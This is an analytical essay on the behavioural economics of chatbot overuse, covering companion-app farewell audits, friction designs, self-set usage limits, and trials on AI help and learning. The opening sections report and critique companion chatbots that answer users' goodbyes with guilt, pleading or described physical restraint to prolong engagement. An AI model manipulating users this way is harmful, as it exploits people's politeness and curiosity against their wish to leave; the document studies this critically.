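Unlike someone closing a website, someone leaving a chatbot may say goodbye first, which gives the chatbot a chance to respond. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looked for farewells in three sets of conversations. Users said goodbye in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of those in each of the other two sets, which came from a wellbeing app called Flourish and a companion from an earlier study. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, in some cases appearing more than half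 the time.

The researchers then audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye, and two people classified the app's reply. Replies counted as manipulative if, for example, they made the user feel guilty, suggested the user would miss something by leaving, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. The rate of manipulative replies was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. Flourish produced no manipulative replies. The paper's headline rate of 37 per cent excludes Flourish; including it would lower the rate to 31 per cent.

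The replies came from real apps, but no real user was leaving. They also don't prove that the companies planned this behaviour. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written to be possessive may simply have stayed in role. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, instructions or something else. Flourish shows that a companion app can operate without it.

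In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. They then sent a ready-made goodbye and received one of six replies at random. After that, they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people read a similar exchange with a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

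| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Holds out something more to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

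All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing." The paper reports up to a 14-fold increase in messages, although the averages in its table work out to nearly 16-fold. The neutral reply drew about one message for every four people, so the increase amounts to between three and four more messages per person.

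People who sent more messages had not necessarily changed their minds about leaving. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back, and in about three quarters the participant repeated that they were going. Many were polite, even when the chatbot had just described grabbing their arm. When the chatbot promised one more thing, everyone who wrote back showed curiosity. Statistical tests linked the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. But participants rated these feelings after the chat, so some of the ratings may reflect the extra conversation rather than the chatbot's reply that started it.

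A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the "one more thing" reply again after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat, and it worked equally well after both. Participants who received it were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye, but expected no more enjoyment from continuing.

The experiment can't separate the effect of emotional pressure from the effect of leaving the conversation open. The neutral reply wished the participant a peaceful day and closed the conversation, whereas the other replies all left something to respond to. A friendly question about tomorrow's plans might also have kept people chatting, but no group received one. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so nobody was leaving to catch a train or go to bed.

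The effect on total use may be small. If 12 to 23 per cent of conversations contain a goodbye and 37 per cent of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, about 4 to 9 per cent of conversations include such a reply. Even if each one added 82 seconds, as the most effective one did, the average conversation would grow by about seven seconds at most. This rough estimate combines figures from different apps, and it would be higher for people who chat for longer and say goodbye more often. The experiments can't show whether people who get these replies every night learn to ignore them or stop trying to leave.

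The risk to the company depends on the tactic. Readers who saw the chatbot grab the user or plead for company were much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it, and they more often thought the company deserved to be sued. When the chatbot demanded an answer, readers were more likely to say they would quit and warn others, but not more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" reply had no detectable effect on any of these measures, although readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Readers only imagined using the app, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do. But the pattern matches Luguri and Strahilevitz's finding that customers punish crude pressure and largely don't object to subtle pressure, so a company can't rely on complaints to identify the replies that keep people against their wishes.

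### Adding friction to a chatbot

Friction can also slow people down for their own benefit. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six versions of a chatbot, each making every exchange harder in a different way. Two asked more of the user. One of these required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many, and the other made users draft their own answer first. Two restricted access to the reply, either by showing it for 15 seconds at a time or by blurring it unless the user held down four keys. The last two changed the reply, either by limiting it to one sentence or by answering only with questions.

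Each of the 24 participants wrote eight short paragraphs, one with each of the six friction versions, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. All six frictions made the task feel harder and take longer. Writing with the ordinary chatbot took an average of 3.15 minutes, and the 20-word rule added 3.41 minutes. Writing with any of the frictions also took longer on average than writing without AI. But people felt more ownership of what they wrote. On a five-point scale, ownership averaged 2.0 with the ordinary chatbot, 4.25 with the version that only asked questions and 4.7 without AI.

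Some participants worked around the rules. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies back in to reach the word count. For others, whether the friction helped depended on what they needed. The chatbot that asked questions suited people who hadn't yet formed a view, but frustrated one who had a view and wanted evidence for it.

Chen and Gero's study can't show whether friction reduces chatbot use. They weren't trying to reduce it, and participants had to finish the task and couldn't switch to another chatbot, as a frustrated user at home could. When the chatbot gave one-sentence replies, people sent 6.04 messages per task instead of 2.13, so a company that looked only at message counts would have judged the slower version a large success.

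Break reminders are a milder kind of friction and have less evidence behind them. OpenAI has shown them during long ChatGPT sessions since August 2025. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. No published randomised test seems to have measured whether such reminders shorten conversations. Netflix viewers stopped earlier when autoplay was turned off, but a reminder that users can dismiss with one tap leaves the default unchanged. Like an on-screen clock, it would mainly help users who had lost track of time.

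### Friction made of words

A chatbot's plea adds no steps to leaving, since the user can close the app without answering, whereas a button that takes three extra clicks adds the same steps for everyone who wants to press it. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, all participants had the same button for ending the conversation and the same pop-up asking them to confirm. Only the chatbot's words differed, and they were enough to keep people in the conversation. Part of the obstacle was social, since participants gave the chatbot polite excuses.

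Words can also change what the user expects to gain by staying, which makes the comparison with a default less exact. Autoplay doesn't change what the user expects from the next episode, but a user who reads "One more thing" expects the chatbot to have something to add. The phrase is misleading if nothing useful follows, but the delay helps the user if the chatbot has remembered, for example, that their train is cancelled.

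Companies can combine both kinds of friction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, quote the message Character.AI showed people deleting their accounts, which warned they would lose "the love that we shared." The message appeared in an ordinary dialogue box and was the same for everyone. A chatbot could make a similar appeal based on the user's own history, and try again if the first attempt failed.

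None of these studies compares the same obstacle delivered in words and through the interface. Chen and Gero's experiment comes closest. Participants sent an average of 3.42 messages per task to the chatbot that answered with questions, against 2.13 to the ordinary one. The two versions that restricted access to the reply did not increase messages, and one participant gave up on the timed version and wrote the paragraph alone. This is only suggestive, because the experiment had 24 participants and the frictions differed in several ways. But it fits the goodbye experiments, where even people who were annoyed and wanted to leave wrote back to say so. An obstacle in the interface makes the product more tiresome, so some people use it less, but the natural response to an obstacle that is itself a message is to send another message, which the company counts as engagement.

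## Offering limits and paying people to cut back

Companies or researchers chose the frictions described so far. People can also choose their own, for example by setting a daily limit on an app, and their choice gives some evidence of how much they want to use it. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues ran a large phone experiment built around such limits. Their estimate that self-control problems cause about a third of social media use comes from this experiment.

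### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited US adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram adverts that gave no hint of the topic. About 2,000 took part, and the main sample is the 1,933 who stayed to the end. Participants installed an app called Phone Dashboard, which checked what was on the screen every five seconds. Their combined time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. The researchers call this social media use, although people also use browsers for shopping, news and work.

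Participants answered four surveys, three weeks apart, and kept the app for six weeks after the last one. At the second survey, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of them a bonus for cutting back for three weeks, starting three weeks later. The bonus paid $50 for each hour by which people reduced their average daily use below a benchmark, up to $150. Because the average covered 20 days, this came to $2.50 for each hour given up.

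A separate random draw gave 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some people could then extend the limit immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. Setting a limit was optional and earned no money, but the survey asked people what limits they would like and encouraged them to enter them in the tool.

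Finally, the researchers told everyone their recent average use and asked them to predict their use over the coming weeks. People could earn a small reward for a prediction within 15 minutes of their actual use.

### What each result identifies

The bonus tested whether using the apps is habit-forming. While it lasted, people who could earn it used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a fall of 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used them for 19 minutes a day less, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes less. If use depended only on that day's temptations and payments, the gap would have closed immediately. The persistence doesn't show what kind of habit is involved. Allcott and colleagues mention that people may have forgotten skills they had learned or let online friendships lapse.

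Participants foresaw that the effect would last, but they hardly acted on it. Someone who knows a bonus is coming and that cutting back gets easier with practice should start early. In the second half of the three-week wait before the bonus, people reduced their use by about 2 minutes a day. The researchers' model predicts a reduction of 16 minutes a day for people who take full account of their habits.

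The limits were a test for self-control problems. Of the people who had the tool, 89 per cent at some point set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had one in the last three weeks. Having the tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. When people freely choose limits that then reduce their use, it suggests that they have a self-control problem and at least partly foresee it.

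If people had kept to their limits, their use would have fallen by 53 minutes a day, but they often extended the limits. They also spent about 12 of the 22 minutes saved on other apps on the same phone. Someone who reached a limit on one chatbot could similarly open another.

The test of naivete compared people's predicted use with their actual use. People with neither the bonus nor the tool used the apps for about 6 minutes a day (roughly 4 per cent) more than they had predicted. They underestimated their use in every survey, although they were shown their recent use at the start of each one. This suggests that people are slightly naive, but they would also underestimate their use if they generally expected to be busier than they turned out to be.

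### How the model reaches 31 per cent

A reduction of 22 minutes out of 153 is about 14%, much less than a third. To get from that reduction to the estimate of a third, Allcott and colleagues use a model in which people feel an extra pull at the moment of use, written γ (gamma), that they leave out when they plan. Gamma plays the role that beta plays in the present-bias model. In the late-evening chatbot example, with a beta of 0.6, gamma would be 5.6 (0.4 × 14), the part of the next day's loss that the user ignores that evening.

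In the simple version of the model, daily use in hours is

x = (a + h + γ − p) / k

Here a is the ordinary appeal of the apps, h is the appeal added by habit, and p is the price of an hour, all in dollars per hour. The number k is the price change needed to shift use by one hour a day.

The bonus acted as a price of $2.50 an hour and reduced use by 55.9 minutes (0.932 hours) a day, so k is 2.50/0.932, or about 2.68. A $1 change in the hourly price therefore changes use by about 22 minutes a day.

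Gamma, the size of the extra pull, is calculated from the effect of the limits, which the model assumes remove that pull completely. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes (0.405 hours) in the first three weeks, so gamma is 2.68 × 0.405, or about $1.09 an hour. The same method converts the 6-minute prediction error to $0.27 an hour, so people fail to anticipate about a quarter of the pull.

The last step adds habit. From how quickly the bonus effect faded, the researchers estimate that an extra minute a day over three weeks adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and smaller amounts later. Together these come to about 0.49. If someone permanently cuts their use by one minute, weaker habits therefore remove another 0.49 minutes. That further cut weakens habits again, and so on:

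1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + … = 1/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96

Multiplying 24.3 minutes by 1.96 gives about 48 minutes, which is 31 per cent of 153.

About half of the 31 per cent therefore comes from the measured effect of the limits, and the other half from the calculation about habits. The second half is less certain. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, reaching about 41 minutes a day by the last three weeks according to the published estimates. Instead, it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people became less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits and payments.

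The estimate may also be too low, because people could extend most of the limits, so the tool probably didn't remove all of the extra pull. The researchers' alternative methods put gamma between about $1 and $3 an hour, and most of them imply more overuse. Without any adjustment for habit, the first three weeks imply that self-control problems cause 16 per cent of use. That figure is closer to what the experiment observed than the 31 per cent estimate, which is a long-run prediction.

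Individuals also differ widely from the average. In their June 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 60 minutes for 32 per cent. The 2022 version of the paper, which inferred these differences from how strict people's limits were, put the first share at 26 per cent. Naive people who set no limit would appear to have no self-control problem, so the under-10-minute group may include some of the people with the least insight into their own use.

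People, even heavy users, can overuse the apps and still be better off having them. In the model, the average participant loses about 22 cents a day from overuse, or $4.62 over three weeks. That is close to the $4.20 people were willing to give up, on average, to keep the limit tool for three weeks. Across all US social media users, the brief puts the loss at about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the value users get from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

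### Whether wanting a limit proves a self-control problem

The argument from limits depends on the assumption that people accept restrictions to control themselves. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption with 1,248 members of a US gym. Members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times over the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more, so the obvious reason to choose it is to create pressure to exercise. It was chosen by 64 per cent of members when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16.

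The researchers then offered the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if the member went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Presumably few gym members need help to stay away from the gym, yet between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of the people who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. If that applies to the 12-visit target, only about a quarter of members accepted the contract for more visits but not the one for fewer.

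Carrera and colleagues attribute much of this to noise, meaning that people misjudge what an unfamiliar offer is worth to them. Some may also have felt pressure to say yes to the researchers. The researchers checked whether people had confused the two kinds of contract, or had accepted contracts they expected to satisfy anyway, and neither explained the pattern. Accepting a contract was also unrelated to the study's other measures of self-control problems.

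Some members received information about their past attendance and learned that members tend to overestimate how often they will go. This made them more aware of their present bias but less likely to accept a contract for more visits, whereas the simple theory predicts that awareness makes people more likely to accept. A person who knows they might miss the target also knows they might lose $80. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who accepted the contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, partly because many missed the target.

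The gym study shows a problem with using acceptance of a contract to measure present bias, but it doesn't imply that the bias is rare. Carrera and colleagues estimated the bias from what members would pay for an incentive. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra $1 a visit at about $8. If they would pay $10, they must also value the push to go more often. The researchers estimated a beta of 0.55 and a believed beta of 0.84, a larger bias than most of the effort experiments found.

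Another objection is that new information, as well as present bias, can change people's plans. Strack and Taubinsky prove that, when people choose along a single scale such as how much work to do now, changed plans rule out consistent preferences only if everyone who ranked one option above another in advance reverses that ranking later. Real data almost never show this. In one food study they discuss, stable differences between people explained only 4 to 11 per cent of the variation in who switched to less healthy food. They also show that adding data on who accepts a commitment contract doesn't solve the problem.

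This objection applies less to Allcott and colleagues than the one from the gym does, because they compared randomly chosen groups instead of counting changes of plan. Unexpected events should affect both groups equally. New information also can't explain why people would want limits, since someone who is unsure about tomorrow has a reason to avoid a limit in case they need the app.

Noise and pressure are harder to dismiss. Allcott and colleagues offer three replies to the gym study:

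- Their participants lived with their limits for 12 weeks, while the gym members made a single choice about an unfamiliar contract.
- The price method used in the gym study gives an even larger self-control problem when they apply it to their bonus. They asked people to choose between the bonus and a fixed payment, and 24 per cent said they had valued the bonus more highly because it would give them a reason to use their phone less.
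- People with stricter limits also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut back. The gym study found no such pattern for its contracts.

Random error can't easily explain all of this. But the first reply has a weakness, because a limit, like a default pension contribution, stays in place until someone changes it. Still, unlike a pension contribution, a limit interrupts people day after day, and only about 4 per cent of them permanently switched the limits off.

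Pressure from the researchers could explain more. A participant who wanted to please them could report a phone problem, set strict limits, value the tool highly and use the phone less, knowing that the app was recording it. But the effect lasted for six weeks after the final survey, when this motive had presumably weakened. Unlike the gym study, this study didn't offer anyone a useless tool or one with the opposite purpose, so it doesn't show how many people would have accepted anything they were offered.

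The tool may also have worked partly by keeping people aware of the time, since it warned them five minutes and one minute before a limit ran out. The experiment is good evidence that many people use these apps more than they want to, but weaker evidence about how much of this overuse comes from present bias.

### Limits in an online game

In *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, Acland and Chow (2018) offered players of an online game optional tools for limiting their play. About a quarter of the players used them, mostly people who had been playing longer and more often than the rest. Half of those who used the tools did so at least about 60 per cent of the time.

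Offering the tools shortened sessions by 2.8 per cent and made them 6.1 per cent less frequent, but players stayed with the game for 5.5 per cent more weeks. Multiplying these averages suggests that players spent about 9 per cent less time on the game each week, but only about 4 per cent less in total. These effects are averages over everyone who was offered the tools, including the three-quarters who didn't use them, so the effects on people who did may be much larger.

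Take-up was far lower than the 89 per cent in the phone study, where the survey guided people through choosing their limits. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. If a chatbot company put a limit option in a settings menu, even fewer people would probably use it.

Acland and Chow suggest that the tools made the game more rewarding, which kept people playing for more weeks. If the same happened with a chatbot, a company that charges a flat monthly fee would gain, while one that depends on adverts would lose some advertising time every week. The evidence comes from one game, and the effect may not carry over to a product people use for work.

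### Contracts that students write for themselves

The closest thing to a self-set limit on AI use comes from a university programming course. *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (Padiyath, Shen and Ericson, 2026) describes how 217 students could write contracts with themselves. In the second week, students wrote down their goals and their rules for using tools such as ChatGPT. One rule was to ask for help only after 30 to 40 minutes of trying alone. Students looked at their contracts again after each of two midterm exams. They earned a few marks for completing the exercise, but nobody checked whether they followed their rules.

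Of the 185 students who completed the final reflection, 58 per cent said the contract had changed how they thought about using AI. Another 25 per cent said they already had an approach of their own. But 13 per cent reported forgetting the contract between the exercises, and 11 per cent gave up, under pressure, rules they valued. One student described starting an assignment too late, feeling that it simply had to be handed in, and turning to AI.

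That student's account fits present bias, because the effort of doing the work was immediate and the lost learning would come later. It also fits the planning fallacy, if the student had underestimated the assignment. The students who forgot their contracts needed a reminder rather than a stricter rule. Students reported all of these figures to their teachers in a graded exercise, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the contracts changed how much anyone used AI.

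One student suggested a screen-time limit for AI tools, similar to the one Allcott and colleagues offered for social media. Nothing in the contracts stopped a student from typing another prompt.

### Trials that delay access to a chatbot

Two experiments did restrict access, but the researchers or their software decided when. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 students in Berlin had 25 minutes to study an economics text before a test. One group had only the text, another could also use an AI tutor throughout, and a third could use the tutor only after the first 10 minutes. The researchers had expected the delay to help by making students read first.

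*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) describes a study in which 105 students in Barcelona read three short texts about social media and answered questions on each. One group could always use a chatbot, another never could, and in the third a program decided when to allow it, based on signs such as how many wrong answers the student had given. All three groups later took a test without the chatbot.

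| Access while studying | Berlin: test score compared with no access (standard deviations) | Barcelona: average test score (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.25 |
| Delayed or timed | +0.13 | 5.11 |
| Unrestricted | +0.34 | 4.03 |

Unrestricted access gave the best results in the Berlin study and the worst in the Barcelona study. The difference between delayed and unrestricted access in Berlin was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so the delay may have done no harm. The Barcelona study assigned whole sessions to a condition instead of individual students, and it had only nine sessions, so one session with particularly tired or able students could have affected its results.

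The tasks may explain some of the disagreement. In Berlin, students had nothing to hand in while they studied, so the tutor could help them understand the text but couldn't do an exercise for them. In Barcelona, students had to answer a question correctly before they could see the next one, and some pasted the questions into the chatbot. The researchers had also strongly encouraged them to use it whenever it was available. Unrestricted access may do more harm when students can have the chatbot do the exercises they are supposed to learn from.

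The Barcelona results also don't show that timed access works better than a ban, because students with timed access scored about the same as those with no access. Of the students with timed access, 43 per cent never used the chatbot.

The Berlin study raises a more basic problem with using people's plans as the standard. After the test, the students said that someone should read for about 16 or 17 minutes before turning to an AI tutor. Those with unrestricted access sent their first prompt after about 6 minutes on average, too soon by the students' own standard, yet they did best. A tool that held them to their stated ideal might have lowered their scores. The students were judging what would work, not how long they wanted to spend, but people who set limits on an assistant will often rely on the same kind of judgement.

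Neither experiment can measure present bias, because students didn't choose the restrictions in advance. With the contracts, students chose their own rules, but nothing enforced them. Applying the phone design to a chatbot would mean both letting users set a limit the day before and enforcing it.

### Why minutes are a poor unit for an assistant

For a companion app, such a limit could reasonably be in minutes, because a user may simply want less conversation. Minutes are a much less useful measure for an assistant that people use for work. The phone model assumes that every hour has the same extra pull of $1.09, but how much of the downsides a user ignores could differ completely between an hour of debugging and an hour of idle chat at midnight. An average would then be inaccurate for both.

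Paying people to cut back would have a similar problem. On social media, a payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 39 per cent. If an assistant saves an office worker an hour of unpaid overtime, the same payment would hardly affect their work use, but it might well reduce their chatting. The total reduction would depend mostly on how people divide their time between work and chat. People could also earn the payment by pasting in a whole task and taking the answer, which is quicker than working through the task with the assistant's help.

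The Berlin trial shows that a time limit can do little to restrict use. Students with 25 minutes of access sent an average of 6.1 prompts, while those with 15 minutes sent 7.0, which is not a significant difference. The prompts from the 15-minute group were also slightly longer. Fischer and colleagues suggest that students accumulated questions while waiting and then asked them in a burst.

Timed access can change what people ask for as well as how often they ask. In Barcelona, students with timed access made about 2.5 requests each, compared with 11 for those with unrestricted access. Rotter and colleagues also report that the timed group never asked for summaries and seemed more likely to paste in a question and ask for the answer. Counting minutes or messages would show the drop in use, but not that a larger share of the remaining use may have replaced the student's own thinking.

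Padiyath and colleagues report that the students in the programming course mostly wrote rules about when to ask for help and what kind to accept, rather than about total time. A student might accept an explanation of a concept but not the finished code, a rule that an hour of explanation wouldn't break but a ten-second request for the code would. Measuring overuse of a work assistant therefore means counting the tasks that people hand over after planning to do them themselves. A limit would also have to apply to particular tasks rather than total time, for example by having the assistant refuse to write tomorrow's essay while still answering questions about it.

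## Using AI to avoid effort

Present bias may lead people to use a general AI assistant mainly to avoid effort, whereas it leads them to use a social media feed for pleasure. For example, a student who has an assistant write an essay due the next day avoids an evening's work but learns less, and may not enjoy using the assistant at all.

The student's plan can fail in the same way as in the late-evening chat. If AI saves effort worth 9 on the day but loses skill worth 14 later, a student with a beta of 0.6 plans to write the essay alone but then hands it over, because the lost skill counts for only 8.4 that evening. With a beta of 0.75, it counts for 10.5, so the student keeps to the plan, but would hand the essay over if the effort saved rose to 11. Handing over work can also become a habit, because skipping the practice makes the next essay harder to write alone.

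For *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US computing students. Several compared their AI use to an addiction, although the interviewers never used the word. The students meant a loss of control rather than enjoyment. Some said they had resolved to stop, then went back to AI when the next assignment was due. But students also felt ashamed of using AI even in courses that allowed it, so some of their regret may come from other people's disapproval.

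Other students plan to use AI heavily. Padiyath and colleagues quote one who would rather get the marks without understanding the material than understand it and miss the marks, because they wanted a degree and a well-paid job. This student isn't breaking a plan, though a teacher might call that overuse.

Much of the laboratory evidence on present bias concerns tedious work, so it is closer to using AI to avoid effort than to late-night chatting. The findings are mixed, though. In *Task completion without commitment*, 50 of 82 participants made consistent choices about an unpleasant task in every test. Of those 50, 29 always did the task on the first day it was available, even when waiting would have meant less work. People who like to get chores out of the way may also be quick to hand them to AI, so handing off a chore is weak evidence of present bias.

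### Predicted and actual use

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 US participants, using small tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding another word for "enjoy" or summarising a short text. In the first experiment, 498 people could ask a chatbot for help with each task and did so 47 per cent of the time. A separate group read the same tasks and chose AI for 33 per cent of them. The gap was wider for the easier tasks, at 38 per cent against 20 per cent.

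This gap may not reflect naivete, though it resembles the result of the phone study, in which people used social media more than they had predicted. The 33 per cent is based on how people said they would prefer to complete each task, and someone can prefer to do a sum alone while expecting to use the chatbot. Because the two figures come from different groups, they also can't show that anyone departed from their own plan. The people doing the tasks had a chat box in front of them, and as paid crowd workers they may have wanted to finish quickly.

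Augenblick and Rabin's *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019) avoids these problems. Over seven weeks, 100 people predicted how much transcription they would choose to do, and the same people later made the choice. They foresaw only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias. A similar study of AI use would ask people on Monday which of Thursday's tasks they expected to hand over to an AI, then give them all the tasks on Thursday and record which ones they handed over.

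Even that study would need different tasks. Nobody loses much skill by letting a chatbot add 27 and 56, so a present-biased person would have little later harm to ignore.

### The illusion of time saved

People may also use AI for small tasks because they think it is faster than it is. In the second experiment by Yu and colleagues, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take, and another 1,001 were randomly assigned to do them alone or with AI. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance, and on the easier tasks it made people 10 seconds slower. Predictions for working alone were about right, but tasks with AI took 86.2 seconds instead of the predicted 43.3. Writing the prompt took more than half of that time.

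A mistaken belief that AI saves time can explain why people use it where it doesn't, since even someone with no present bias (a beta of 1) will use the chatbot if they expect to save nearly a minute. The belief explains the gap between 33 and 47 per cent less directly, because the people who stated preferences presumably shared it. It could still explain the gap if speed matters more to someone with a task to finish than to someone considering the task in the abstract.

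AI did make the tasks feel easier. People assigned to use it rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for people working alone. They had expected a larger reduction, but someone who uses AI without saving time may still get some of the reduction in effort they wanted. In the first experiment, people who chose AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, though people who found the tasks harder may have been more likely to choose it.

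The third experiment tested whether using AI makes people more likely to use it again. Participants first did two tasks with AI, did two tasks alone, or filled in a personality questionnaire. They then chose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had worked alone. The questionnaire group chose AI about as often as those who had worked alone, so the difference came from having used AI rather than from having worked alone. People who had used AI were also less likely to recognise that working alone was faster. This could be the start of a habit, but the choice came only minutes later, and people may have continued with the method the researchers had given them.

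The evidence that people overestimate how much time AI saves on longer work is already dated. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an experiment in which programmers expected AI to speed them up but took 20 per cent longer. METR, the AI evaluation organisation that ran the experiment, collected the data between February and June 2025 (METR, 2026). Its follow-up produced an unreliable result, partly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so leaving them out understates the time saved. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (Birchtree, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026. Programmers who expect to save time may now be right, but better models do little to save time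 on simple sums because users still have to type the question.

### Performance after the help has gone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured the delayed harm from AI help in three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants. One group worked through problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost access without warning and had to work on three more problems alone. The other group never had AI. Participants could skip any problem and weren't penalised for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

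| Experiment | People analysed | Final problems solved: after AI / never had AI | Final problems skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by asking the AI. The exclusion rules removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the other group. The second experiment screened people with an unaided test beforehand, and the gap between the groups in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17 in the first. The gap in how often they skipped problems could be due to chance. The evidence that people did worse is therefore stronger than the evidence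 that they gave up more often.

Even the drop in performance may reflect missed practice more than damage from AI, because the comparison group had worked through all the earlier problems alone. Annoyance at losing the AI's help may also have lowered scores, and nobody tested participants again later to see whether the drop lasted. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. The two kinds of user did similarly well on the initial test, but they chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

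*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar pattern among 52 programmers, who had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. The half given an AI assistant that could write all the code scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. The four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions about that code averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, but they suggest that a few follow-up questions can matter more for learning than who wrote the code.

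The programmers received a flat $150 and instructions to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to learn the library. The experiment measures what they failed to learn, but can't show whether they would have wanted to learn it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent did so in the next pilot despite a stricter warning. The people most reluctant to work without AI are the hardest to keep in a comparison group, as with the developers who turned METR down.

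Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. In tests without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher the same day and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most used it to explain concepts, and the gains faded among the few who had it write for them. Unlike the programmers, these students had a financial reason to do well on the tests. They had little to gain by finishing early, because they had to stay for most of the hour. Both groups studied for about the same time. The experiment therefore removed one of the main ways of avoiding effort, since a student at home could use AI to finish in ten minutes and go out.

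In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price of help for people working on logic puzzles worth one point each. Some of the 124 participants could pay to reveal the position of one object during the middle phase. They asked 6.67 times on average when help was priced at 0.1 points, and 3.33 times at 0.18 points. Between the first and last phases, which had no help, people with cheap help improved by 1.32 correct objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with none by 1.95. All of these differences are statistically weak. Still, the researchers changed use through its price, as the bonus in the phone study did, which is better than comparing people who chose different amounts.

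Other randomised trials also had mixed results. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a trial with about a thousand school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised their practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered their later exam scores by 17 per cent, while a version that gave hints did not detectably lower exam scores. In another trial, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) found no harm once participants no longer had AI, and modest gains for less educated participants, although its follow-up questions were about the task participants had just done.

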